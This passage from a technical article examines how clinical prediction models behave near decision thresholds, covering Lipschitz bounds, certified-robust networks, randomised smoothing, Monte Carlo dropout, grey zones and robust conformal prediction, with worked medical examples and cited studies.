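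The team then simulated 1,500 patients whose yearly risk of death rose evenly from almost zero to 15%, with no jump anywhere. The standard method splits patients at many cut-offs and keeps the one with the most statistically significant difference in survival. It always found an "optimal" cut-off, close to the patients' average, because a split near the middle gives two large groups to compare. When the team selected sicker or healthier patients, the cut-off moved with them. The method did find real jumps when they were large compared with the gradual rise in risk, but finding a cut-off doesn't show that a jump exists.

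A treatment threshold can make sense even if the patient's risk doesn't jump there. Giannoni and colleagues give the example of a heart transplant. If the risk without a transplant falls gradually as oxygen uptake rises, while the risk with a transplant stays the same, the sensible threshold is the uptake at which the two risks are equal. Better drugs would move that threshold even if both curves stayed smooth. A cut-off in a guideline is therefore not in itself a reason for a developer to build a step into a score.

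### Small changes that should flip the decision

Some small changes in the input do signal a large change in what the patient needs. For example, two X-rays may differ only by a hairline fracture, or two notes only by the word "no".

This puts a lower limit on L, as it did for similar-looking scans with different labels. Suppose one input should score at least m above the threshold t, and another, at distance d, should score at least m below it. Their scores then differ by at least 2m, and the Lipschitz condition allows a difference of at most L · d. Therefore

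L ≥ 2m/d

The limit applies to any score that gets both cases right by that margin, whatever model produces it. It also restricts the guarantee, because if both scores have a margin of exactly m, the safe radius m/L can be at most d/2, half the distance between the two inputs.

In an X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a fracture line 60 pixels long and 1 pixel wide, with a contrast of 0.1, changes the image by 0.1 × √60, or about 0.77, in ℓ2 distance. If the scores with and without the fracture should be on opposite sides of the threshold, each 0.2 away from it, L must be at least 0.4/0.77, or about 0.52. The safe radius is then at most 0.39. Brightening every pixel by 0.0008, a fifth of the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, reaches that distance. A developer who wants a guarantee against ordinary changes in brightness has to accept a smaller margin on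 fractures, or use a distance that treats a fracture as a larger change than a brighter exposure.

The limit is even stricter for text. "No evidence of pneumonia" and "evidence of pneumonia" differ by a one-word edit, so with the same margins L must be at least 0.4 per edit. The safe radius is then at most half an edit, so the guarantee doesn't cover changing even one word.

### Models that respond too little

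A model can also fail by barely reacting when a patient gets much worse. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tested this in models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data. They trained the models on two datasets, of 21,139 and 30,681 cases. The models included neural networks, logistic regression and tree ensembles.

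Developers usually test a model on a small share of the original records. In the smaller dataset, that share was 15%, or about 3,200 cases, and only about 420 of those patients died, too few to cover every kind of emergency. So the team, with guidance from doctors, created artificial patients with dangerous or rapidly worsening measurements. Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) calls them "test patients".

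The mortality models missed 66% of the injuries in these test cases. The team had calibrated the models and tuned their thresholds beforehand, so an unsuitable default threshold doesn't explain the misses. Models that predict five-year survival from breast and lung cancer had similar weaknesses. According to TechTarget, the mortality models raised no alerts for very slow breathing or low blood sugar. They also overestimated the risk from moderate injuries and underestimated it from severe ones. This happens when a score rises too slowly as patients get worse.

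Artificial patients may combine measurements in ways that are rare in real ones. Treatment may also explain some of the misses. Intensive-care staff usually correct low blood sugar quickly, so many of these patients survive, and a model trained on their outcomes predicts little added risk of death from low blood sugar. Its predictions could be accurate for treated patients, but they would be useless for alerting staff that a new patient needs treatment.

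Limiting a score's slope can make this problem worse. Suppose a patient scores 0.05 while breathing 16 times a minute, and the hospital alerts at 0.30. If breathing slows to 4 and nothing else changes, the score must rise by an average of at least 0.021 per breath to trigger an alert. If the developer limits the slope to 0.01 per breath, the score can't exceed 0.17.

A patient can deteriorate without the model's inputs clearly showing it. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* tested three kinds of model on patients who had received stem cells from a donor. Using the highest risk estimate from five versions of the model for each patient, every kind detected more than 90% of the patients who died. For one patient they missed, however, none of them estimated a risk above 18%, because the recorded laboratory values did not clearly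 show the deterioration. In the formula, d was close to zero, so only a very large L could have separated this patient from one who was recovering. The remedy in such cases is to record something else about the patient.

### Testing both kinds of change

A low flip rate is a good sign only if the input changes tested should not have altered the decision. A score that gave every patient the same number would pass the RISED stability check, because no decision would ever flip.

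To catch such a model, developers need to pair each test of stability with a test of a change that should alter the decision.

| Starting point | Change that should not alter the decision | Change that should |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine of 120 µmol/L, with a baseline of 80 | A repeat reading of 124 | A rise to 170 |
| X-ray of an intact bone | A slightly brighter exposure | A hairline fracture |
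| "No evidence of pneumonia" | "Pneumonia unlikely" | "Evidence of pneumonia" |

Suppose one model flips 3% of its decisions after harmless input changes and 40% after important ones, while a second model flips 6% and 95%, respectively. If the developer reports only the results for harmless changes, the first model looks more stable, even though it misses 60% of the important changes.

Some of the important changes should be no larger than the harmless ones, as in the pneumonia example, where the important change is the smaller of the two. Otherwise a model could pass by reacting to the size of a change instead of its meaning.

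Clinicians should decide which changes belong in each column, based on what the patient would need before any treatment. Recorded deaths are a poor substitute for this judgment. Going by deaths in the intensive-care data that Lengerich and colleagues studied, a patient whose creatinine rises from 4 to 7 mg/dL would appear to have become safer.

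## Ways to steady a decision near the threshold, and their costs

If harmless changes flip too many decisions, a developer can rebuild the model, average several scores or change the decision rule. Each option has drawbacks, such as lower accuracy, more computing, more work for clinicians or later alerts.

### Networks built with a fixed constant

Bounds on L for a finished network are often too large to be useful, so some developers set a limit on L before training starts. In spectral normalisation, the developer calculates each layer's spectral norm, which is the most the layer can stretch an ℓ2 distance, and divides the layer's weights by that number throughout training so that no layer can stretch distances. If the functions between the layers don't stretch distances either, L is at most 1 for the whole network.

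This can leave the network flatter than it needs to be. In the small creatinine network used earlier, the two layers had stretch factors of √2 and 5. Dividing each layer by its factor reduces the product of these factors before the sigmoid to 1, but cuts the steepest actual slope from 4 to 4/7.07, or 0.57, which is little more than half of what the bound allows.

Orthogonal layers waste less because a square orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its inputs. This leaves every distance unchanged, so the matrix's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to produce such layers. The Cayley transform converts a simpler kind of matrix, which training can adjust freely, into an orthogonal one. Björck's method moves an ordinary matrix towards the nearest orthogonal one in repeated steps.

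Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) showed in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* how much stability a small Lipschitz constant can provide in principle. If training cases with different labels are more than c apart, some function with a constant of at most 2/c classifies every training case correctly and keeps each decision under any perturbation smaller than c/2. Their function is 1 at each positive case and −1 at each negative case, moves steadily to 0 at a distance of c/2, and stays at 0 everywhere else. Its sign gives the decision.

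For 95% of the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the nearest image of a different digit is at least 4.06 away in ℓ2. That would allow a safe radius of about 2, compared with the average of 0.0122 that Xu and Sivaranjani proved for their digit network. But Huster and colleagues' function only stores the training cases, and they expect it to do badly on new ones. The possible radius also shrinks with c, as the fracture example showed.

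Training methods in 2018 fell well short of this limit. Huster and colleagues penalised the layer product while training digit classifiers. A moderate penalty let them rule out larger perturbations, but a heavier one reduced accuracy and eventually brought no further gain. The same happened on the training images, which suggests that the networks were too limited to fit the data.

They traced part of the problem to the function |x|, which has a slope of −1 below zero and 1 above it, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. They proved that any ReLU network that computes |x| has a layer product of at least 2 under ℓ∞, so a network whose product is held to 1 can't represent it. Many clinical risks have this shape. For example, both low and high values of sodium or potassium are dangerous.

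Later work removed this obstacle by replacing the ReLU. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) uses GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2019. GroupSort sorts numbers within small groups instead of setting negative ones to zero. To compute |x|, the first layer outputs x and −x, GroupSort puts the larger last, and the next layer uses only that value. The layer product is 1. Anil and colleagues proved that networks of this kind, with suitably limited weights, can approximate any function that has the chosen Lipschitz constant.

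Size was another obstacle. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, note that most earlier networks with guarantees of this kind had at most 32 million parameters and improved little when made larger. They trained networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using updates that keep orthogonal matrices orthogonal. They also replaced self-attention, which has no simple Lipschitz bound, with an operation that shifts parts of the image data to neighbouring positions. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their networks improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly after any change within the stated radius.

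Hu and colleagues tested everyday photographs, and a radius of 1 means something different on a medical scan. On the 512 by 512 scan used earlier, brightening every pixel by 0.002 and erasing the faint spot that may be a nodule are both changes of size 1. A network with a certified radius of 1 for that scan would have to make the same decision with and without the spot. Limiting the slope can therefore produce a model that responds too little.

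### Scores that can only rise

A developer may also want the score to rise, or at least not fall, as lactate rises. Nolte and colleagues build this into a network g whose slope in each input lies between −λ and λ:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (the sum of the inputs that should raise the score)

Adding λ to a slope between −λ and λ gives a slope between 0 and 2λ, so f never falls as one of the chosen inputs rises.

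This works best if the distance is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs. L is then the largest slope in any single input, so each slope can take any value in its range regardless of the others. Under ℓ2, the limit applies to the combined size of the slopes. To make f flat in two chosen inputs, g would need a slope of −λ in both, and their combined size of 1.41λ would exceed the limit.

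A score that can only rise with a feature has no glitches in that feature, unlike the breast-lump model that flagged a sample, cleared it and flagged it again. This constraint suits lactate but not breathing rate, because very slow and very fast breathing are both dangerous. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) adds that the guarantee covers a rise in one input while the others stay constant. Creatinine and estimated filtration rate always change together, so the guarantee for creatinine alone may not apply to any real patient.

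Nolte and colleagues mention medicine as a possible use, but their main application is at the Large Hadron Collider, where a network of this kind helps decide which particle collisions to record. A hospital can't tell from that application how much accuracy it would lose on its own patients.

### Averaging over added noise

Randomised smoothing gives a finite constant to a model that has none, including a tree ensemble, without changing the model itself. The developer chooses a noise level σ and then, for each patient:

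1. makes many copies of the input and adds separate bell-curve (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy;
2. runs the model on each copy;
3. averages the scores and compares the average with the threshold.

The smoothed score S̄(x) is the average over infinitely many copies. If S always lies between 0 and 1, S̄ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), about 0.4/σ, under ℓ2 distance.

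To see why, take two inputs x and x′ that are a distance d apart. The noisy copies of each form a bell-shaped cloud, and the two clouds partly overlap. Copies in the overlap contribute equally to both averages. Since no score is below 0 or above 1, the averages can differ by at most the share of one cloud that lies outside the overlap. That share is 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the chance that a number from a standard bell curve falls below z. This is the area under the curve over a strip of width d/σ, and the curve is never higher than 1/√(2π). Therefore

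|S̄(x) − S̄(x′)| ≤ 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1 ≤ d/(σ√(2π))

The proof doesn't require S to be continuous. Suppose a score is 0 when creatinine is below 130 µmol/L and 1 at 130 or above. With σ at 5 µmol/L, the smoothed score rises gradually and is steepest at 130, where its slope is 0.08 per µmol/L. That slope equals the bound, so no smaller constant would work for every score.

A finite Lipschitz constant doesn't necessarily make the decision steadier. With a threshold of 0.5, the smoothed score in this example still crosses at 130, so the decision for a patient at 129 flips after the same small rise as before. With a threshold of 0.10, the crossing point moves to 123.6, and the hospital starts getting alerts for patients the original model cleared.

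Smoothing does help with narrow glitches. Suppose a score is 0.6 everywhere except between 120 and 121 µmol/L, where it drops to 0, and the threshold is 0.5. With the same noise, only about 8% of the copies of a patient at 120.5 fall in that range. The smoothed score is about 0.55, so the patient is no longer wrongly cleared.

Real signals can disappear in the same way. The two X-rays in the fracture example are 0.77 apart, so smoothing with a σ of 1 limits the difference between their scores to 0.30 for any model, less than the 0.4 that the earlier example needed. In return, smoothing keeps L to at most 0.4, so a margin of 0.2 gives a safe radius of 0.5. Brightening every pixel by 0.001 is enough to move an image that far.

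### What smoothing costs

A real system can run only a limited number of copies, so it estimates the average with some error. If each run returns 0 or 1 and the true average is 0.10, the typical error is 0.03 with 100 runs and 0.003 with 10,000. For a patient whose margin is 0.03, 100 runs are too few. A valid guarantee must subtract an allowance for this error from the margin. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, note that an early method based on smoothing made no such correction. They add that running all the copies at once multiplies memory use by the number of copies.

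If the noise is drawn afresh each time, the same input can also get different decisions. Reusing the same noise for every patient prevents this. But the average of a finite number of step functions still has steps, so the bound on L applies only to the exact average over all possible noise.

A better formula for the safe radius reduces this drawback somewhat. Massena and colleagues convert the smoothed score with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ. The converted score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. For a smoothed score of 0.13 and a threshold of 0.10, the converted values are −1.126 and −1.282, so the safe radius is 0.155σ. Dividing the original margin of 0.03 by the general constant gives only 0.075σ.

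The noise also has to suit the data. A patient can't have half a previous admission or a tenth of a diagnosis code, so a developer would need a different kind of random change and a different bound for those inputs.

### Averaging over a network's own variation

Monte Carlo dropout averages scores over random changes inside the network instead of changes to the input. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training, and developers normally disable it when the network goes into use. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same input several times, and average the slightly different scores.

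*Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* compared ordinary networks with networks that averaged 50 such runs, on four imaging tasks. The table gives the results for two-class networks. Disagreement is the share of patients whose images received different classes.

| Task | Disagreement, ordinary network | Disagreement, averaged | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, averaged |
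|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee osteoarthritis | 5% | 2% | 95% | 95% |
| Cervical precancer | 23% | 13% | 73% | 75% |
| Breast density | 22% | 19% | 84% | 85% |
| Eye disease in premature babies | 31% | 25% | 81% | 85% |

Disagreement fell by 7 percentage points on average across all the classification networks, including those with more than two classes. The 95% limits of agreement, which measure how far apart the scores for one patient's images tend to be, narrowed by 16% of the scale. About 20 runs gave nearly all the benefit. Training with dropout made scores more repeatable even with one run per image.

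The gain from averaging was largest near class boundaries. Ordinary training rewards a network for confident answers, so borderline images tend to score near 0 or 1 rather than near 0.5. In one case, an ordinary network gave two photographs of the same precancerous cervix scores of 0.01 and 0.98. Averaging produced more intermediate scores.

Only the cervical images were replicate pairs in the sense used here. The knee test compared each X-ray with its mirror image, a change also used in training. The breast and eye tests compared different views of the same patient, which can show different things. The team trained each network only once. Averaging didn't reliably help networks trained to predict severity as a number, and on the eye images their disagreement rose from 16% to 47% with averaging.

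Monte Carlo dropout adds noise to the network rather than to the patient's data, so the proof for randomised smoothing doesn't apply. The method gives no bound on the Lipschitz constant L and no radius within which the decision is guaranteed to stay the same.

It also does not reduce measurement error, which can only be reduced by repeating the measurement. For the patient with average creatinine in the logistic example, a single repeat test had about a 23% chance of cancelling the alert. Averaging four measurements halves the scatter if their errors are independent, which cuts that chance to about 7%, but it requires four blood samples.

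### Extreme disagreement in cervical screening

*Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cervical screening* (Ahmed, Befano and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger project that compared many combinations of network type, training method and dropout, and eliminated the least repeatable designs before considering accuracy. It used 17,013 images from 9,462 women, with the images sorted into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or worse. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, the median was 0.65 for designs without dropout, 0.74 for those with dropout only in training, and 0.77 for those with Monte Carlo dropout.

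The final model classed one image of a woman as normal and the other as precancer in 0.69% of image pairs. In the Zambian study described earlier, this happened for 23 of 920 women (2.5%), but the women and cameras were different.

*Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening* (Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues, 2024) then tested the model on images from a new smartphone in six countries. Without retraining, the model classified no image as normal and separated precancer from the rest only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60. Its scores for repeat images of the same woman still stayed close together.

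The team retrained the model with growing numbers of women photographed on the new phone, and extreme disagreement stayed between 0% and 2.4%. With the smallest addition for which they give figures, it was 0%, but the model was wrong 65.7% of the time. With the largest, extreme disagreement was 1.9% and the model was wrong 27.8% of the time. Another version also had no extreme disagreement but was wrong 46.1% of the time, so choosing by disagreement alone would have meant accepting many more errors.

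The rate of extreme disagreement is low partly because there is a middle category. A third class adds another boundary to cross, but it makes a direct move from normal to precancer less likely. In the 2022 dropout study, 24% of women changed class between images when the averaged cervical network had three classes, compared with 13% when it had two.

### How wide a grey zone has to be

A hospital can add a middle category to any score. Suppose it clears patients who score below a, alerts on those who score b or more, and sends everyone in between to a clinician. A perturbation of size ε changes the score by at most Lε. A patient goes straight from "clear" to "alert" only if the score rises by more than b − a, so the perturbation can't cause that jump if the middle category is wider than Lε.

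For the kidney rule, L is 0.0125 per µmol/L and one typical scatter is about 12 µmol/L, so Lε is 0.15. A grey zone from 1.92 to 2.08 is wide enough to cover this, and contains both of the example patient's readings, 158 and 162. But if a patient's creatinine rises from 153 to 154, the decision still changes from "clear" to referral to a clinician. Measurement errors can also be larger than one typical scatter. To cover an error twice that size, the zone would need to run from about 1.85 to 2.15 (148 to 172 µmol/L).

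Replacing the threshold with a review zone can increase the total number of changed decisions. On a ward where most scores are low, more patients are near the lower edge of the zone than near the old threshold. But these changes are less serious, because a clinician examines the case instead of the gate acting on it.

A tree ensemble with an infinite L has no such guarantee. The developer can instead make the zone wider than the largest change in score across a set of replicate pairs. With pairs from 300 randomly chosen patients, a zone that wide covers more than 99% of similar patients, at 95% confidence.

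### Grey zones set by accuracy

Most published grey zones are based on accuracy rather than stability. Some cancer tests sort patients into low, intermediate and high score groups. *The Fuzzy ROC* (Parmigiani, 2019) shows how to plot bounds on sensitivity and specificity when a test leaves the middle group unclassified.

In *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) present SA-ROC, a method that lets clinicians set what share of alerts and what share of all-clears must be correct. It tries every score in the hospital's past data as a cut-off. It then alerts at or above the lowest cut-off that meets the alert target and clears patients below the highest cut-off that meets the all-clear target. Patients who score in between need human review.

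They applied it to two mammography products cleared by the US regulator, using 1,000 mammograms, 400 of which showed cancer. The first product ranked cases better, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.882. But when the team required that no cancers be missed among the women cleared, the first product could clear only 167 women and the second 290. Radiologists would still have had to handle 83% and 71% of the mammograms respectively, including those the software flagged. Under a policy that treated any missed cancer as unacceptable, the first product cleared nobody and left every case except its most certain alerts to people.

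The cut-off missed no cancers in this study because it was set at the lowest score that any of the 400 cancers received. A new cancer could score lower. With 400 cases, a hospital can be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.75% of similar cancers would. The targets also depend on how common cancer is, and cancer is far rarer in ordinary screening than the 40% in this sample. Kim and colleagues list both the sample size and the dependence on prevalence as limitations.

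Another weakness is that each target is an average over everyone on one side of a cut-off. Even if 95% of all alerts are correct, the share may be much lower among patients just above the cut-off, whose decisions flip most easily. The method also doesn't guarantee that the zone is wider than Lε. A hospital that wants both properties can calculate both widths and use the larger.

*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models a grey zone in which radiologists decide the cases with intermediate scores, while software decides those with the lowest and highest scores. It finds that this combination substantially outperforms radiologists alone when the software is much more accurate than they are, but may still do no better than the software by itself.

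### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping an alert

When a system scores a patient repeatedly, noise can switch an alert on and off. Suppose the alert is on whenever the score is at least 0.10, and the scores are 0.09, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12. The alert changes state five times. If it instead starts at 0.10 but stops only when the score falls below 0.06, it turns on at the second score and stays on.

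If each reading can be up to ε from the patient's true state, a stable patient's score can be as much as Lε too high at one reading and Lε too low at the next. The thresholds for starting and stopping the alert therefore need to be at least 2Lε apart, so that these errors alone can't start the alert and then stop it.

Stopping an alert at a lower score than the one that starts it causes delay. If a recovering patient's score falls from 0.12 by 0.01 an hour, an alert with a single threshold of 0.10 ends after about two hours, but one that stops at 0.06 ends after about six. A hospital could instead create the gap by raising the starting threshold to 0.12, but a patient whose score is rising at the same rate would then get the alert two hours later, which could matter in sepsis. Two patients with a score of 0.08 can also have different alert states because one of them scored higher earlier,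 and staff need to know why.

Requiring two high scores in a row before alerting can prevent a first false alert, which a lower threshold for ending the alert can't do. If noise alone pushes 1% of a patient's scores over the alert threshold, and one high score is enough to trigger an alert, the chance of at least one false alert in 93 scores is about 61%. Requiring two in a row cuts that chance to about 1% but delays a true alert by one scoring interval, which is 15 minutes for the Epic Sepsis Model.

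That calculation assumes that each score's error is independent. But a mistaken creatinine result stays in the record until the next blood test and affects every score in between. Waiting for a second score helps only if that score includes a new measurement.

### Prediction sets that allow for perturbations

Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible answers instead of one. Using calibration patients whose true answers are known, the developer calculates how badly the model's output fits each patient's true answer, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. For the set to include the true answer for at least 90% of patients, the developer chooses a cutoff that about 90% of these misfits don't exceed. A new patient's set contains every answer whose misfit is at or below the cutoff.

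If the value is 0.80, the set for a mammogram includes "cancer" when the model gives cancer a probability of at least 0.20, and "no cancer" when that probability is at most 0.80. From 0.20 to 0.80, the set contains both answers and the case goes to a clinician, so this method also sets a grey zone.

A perturbation can break the 90% guarantee by pushing the true answer out of the set. Massena and colleagues restore the guarantee by subtracting Lε from every new misfit before comparing the misfit with the limit. If Lε is 0.10, the grey zone in the example expands from 0.20–0.80 to 0.10–0.90. The set then contains the true answer for at least 90% of patients, even if someone perturbs every input by up to ε. This method runs the model only once per patient, but it needs a proven bound on L. If the bound is loose, almost every set will contain both answers, so Massena and colleagues use networks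 built with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

They also show how a developer can keep the ordinary, smaller sets and calculate how far the 90% could fall for perturbations of any size. The calculation needs another group of patients with known answers. They also found that an earlier guarantee was invalid because of a subtle error in how its proof used the data.

Their experiments, like those on LipNeXt, used everyday photographs. The guarantee also assumes that future patients resemble the calibration group, and it holds only on average across all patients. The sets could contain the true answer for 90% of a hospital's patients overall but only 70% of those in a small group.

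### Choosing a steadier threshold

Developers often choose the threshold that gives the fewest errors in their own data. If the error rate changes sharply near that point, a slightly different group of patients would lead to a different threshold. *Hierarchical biomarker thresholding* (Debeaupuis, 2025) adds a penalty that favours thresholds in flatter regions. The method repeats the selection on 200 bootstrap samples of patients and reports how many decisions would have differed.

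On microscope slides of lymph nodes, this flip rate fell from 8.9% without the penalty to 6.1% with it, and on ECG recordings it fell from 12.6% to 9.1%. The error rate on data held back to represent another hospital also fell, from 12.5% to 9.6% on the slides and from 18.7% to 15.2% on the ECGs. But the ECG set contains only 92 patients, and the margins of error around these rates are wide.

These flips come from changing which patients are used to set the threshold, as in the studies of refitted models, not from changing a patient's data. Debeaupuis notes that the method needs enough patients, since extra images of the same people don't help, and that refitting a large model hundreds of times may take too much computation.

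### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a fixed constant | No flip within margin/L | Training a new network | Possible loss of accuracy and of response to small signs of disease |
| Randomised smoothing | No flip within a similar radius, with high probability | Numeric inputs; works with any model | Many runs per patient; lost detail |
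| Monte Carlo dropout | Nothing, though scores for repeat images agreed more often in tests | A network trained with dropout | About 20 runs per patient |
| Grey zone wider than Lε | No direct move between "clear" and "alert" | A bound on L | Clinicians' time |
| Separate on and off thresholds | No repeated switching in a stable patient, if the gap is at least 2Lε | Repeated scores and a bound on L | Alerts that start or end late |
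| Robust conformal prediction | The true answer is in the set for a chosen share of patients, despite perturbations up to ε | A bound on L and representative calibration patients | More cases with two possible answers |
| Penalised threshold selection | No guarantee against changed inputs | Enough patients to resample | Hundreds of refits before use |

Some of these methods depend on others. A grey zone or a robust prediction set needs a usable bound on L, which a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant can supply. Smoothing can also supply a bound for a tree ensemble with numeric inputs. A hospital that can't retrain its vendor's model could therefore still calculate a grey zone if it can run the model many times per patient.

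Changing the score would not help with the kidney rule, which is already smooth. The hospital would instead have to repeat the blood test or change the gate.
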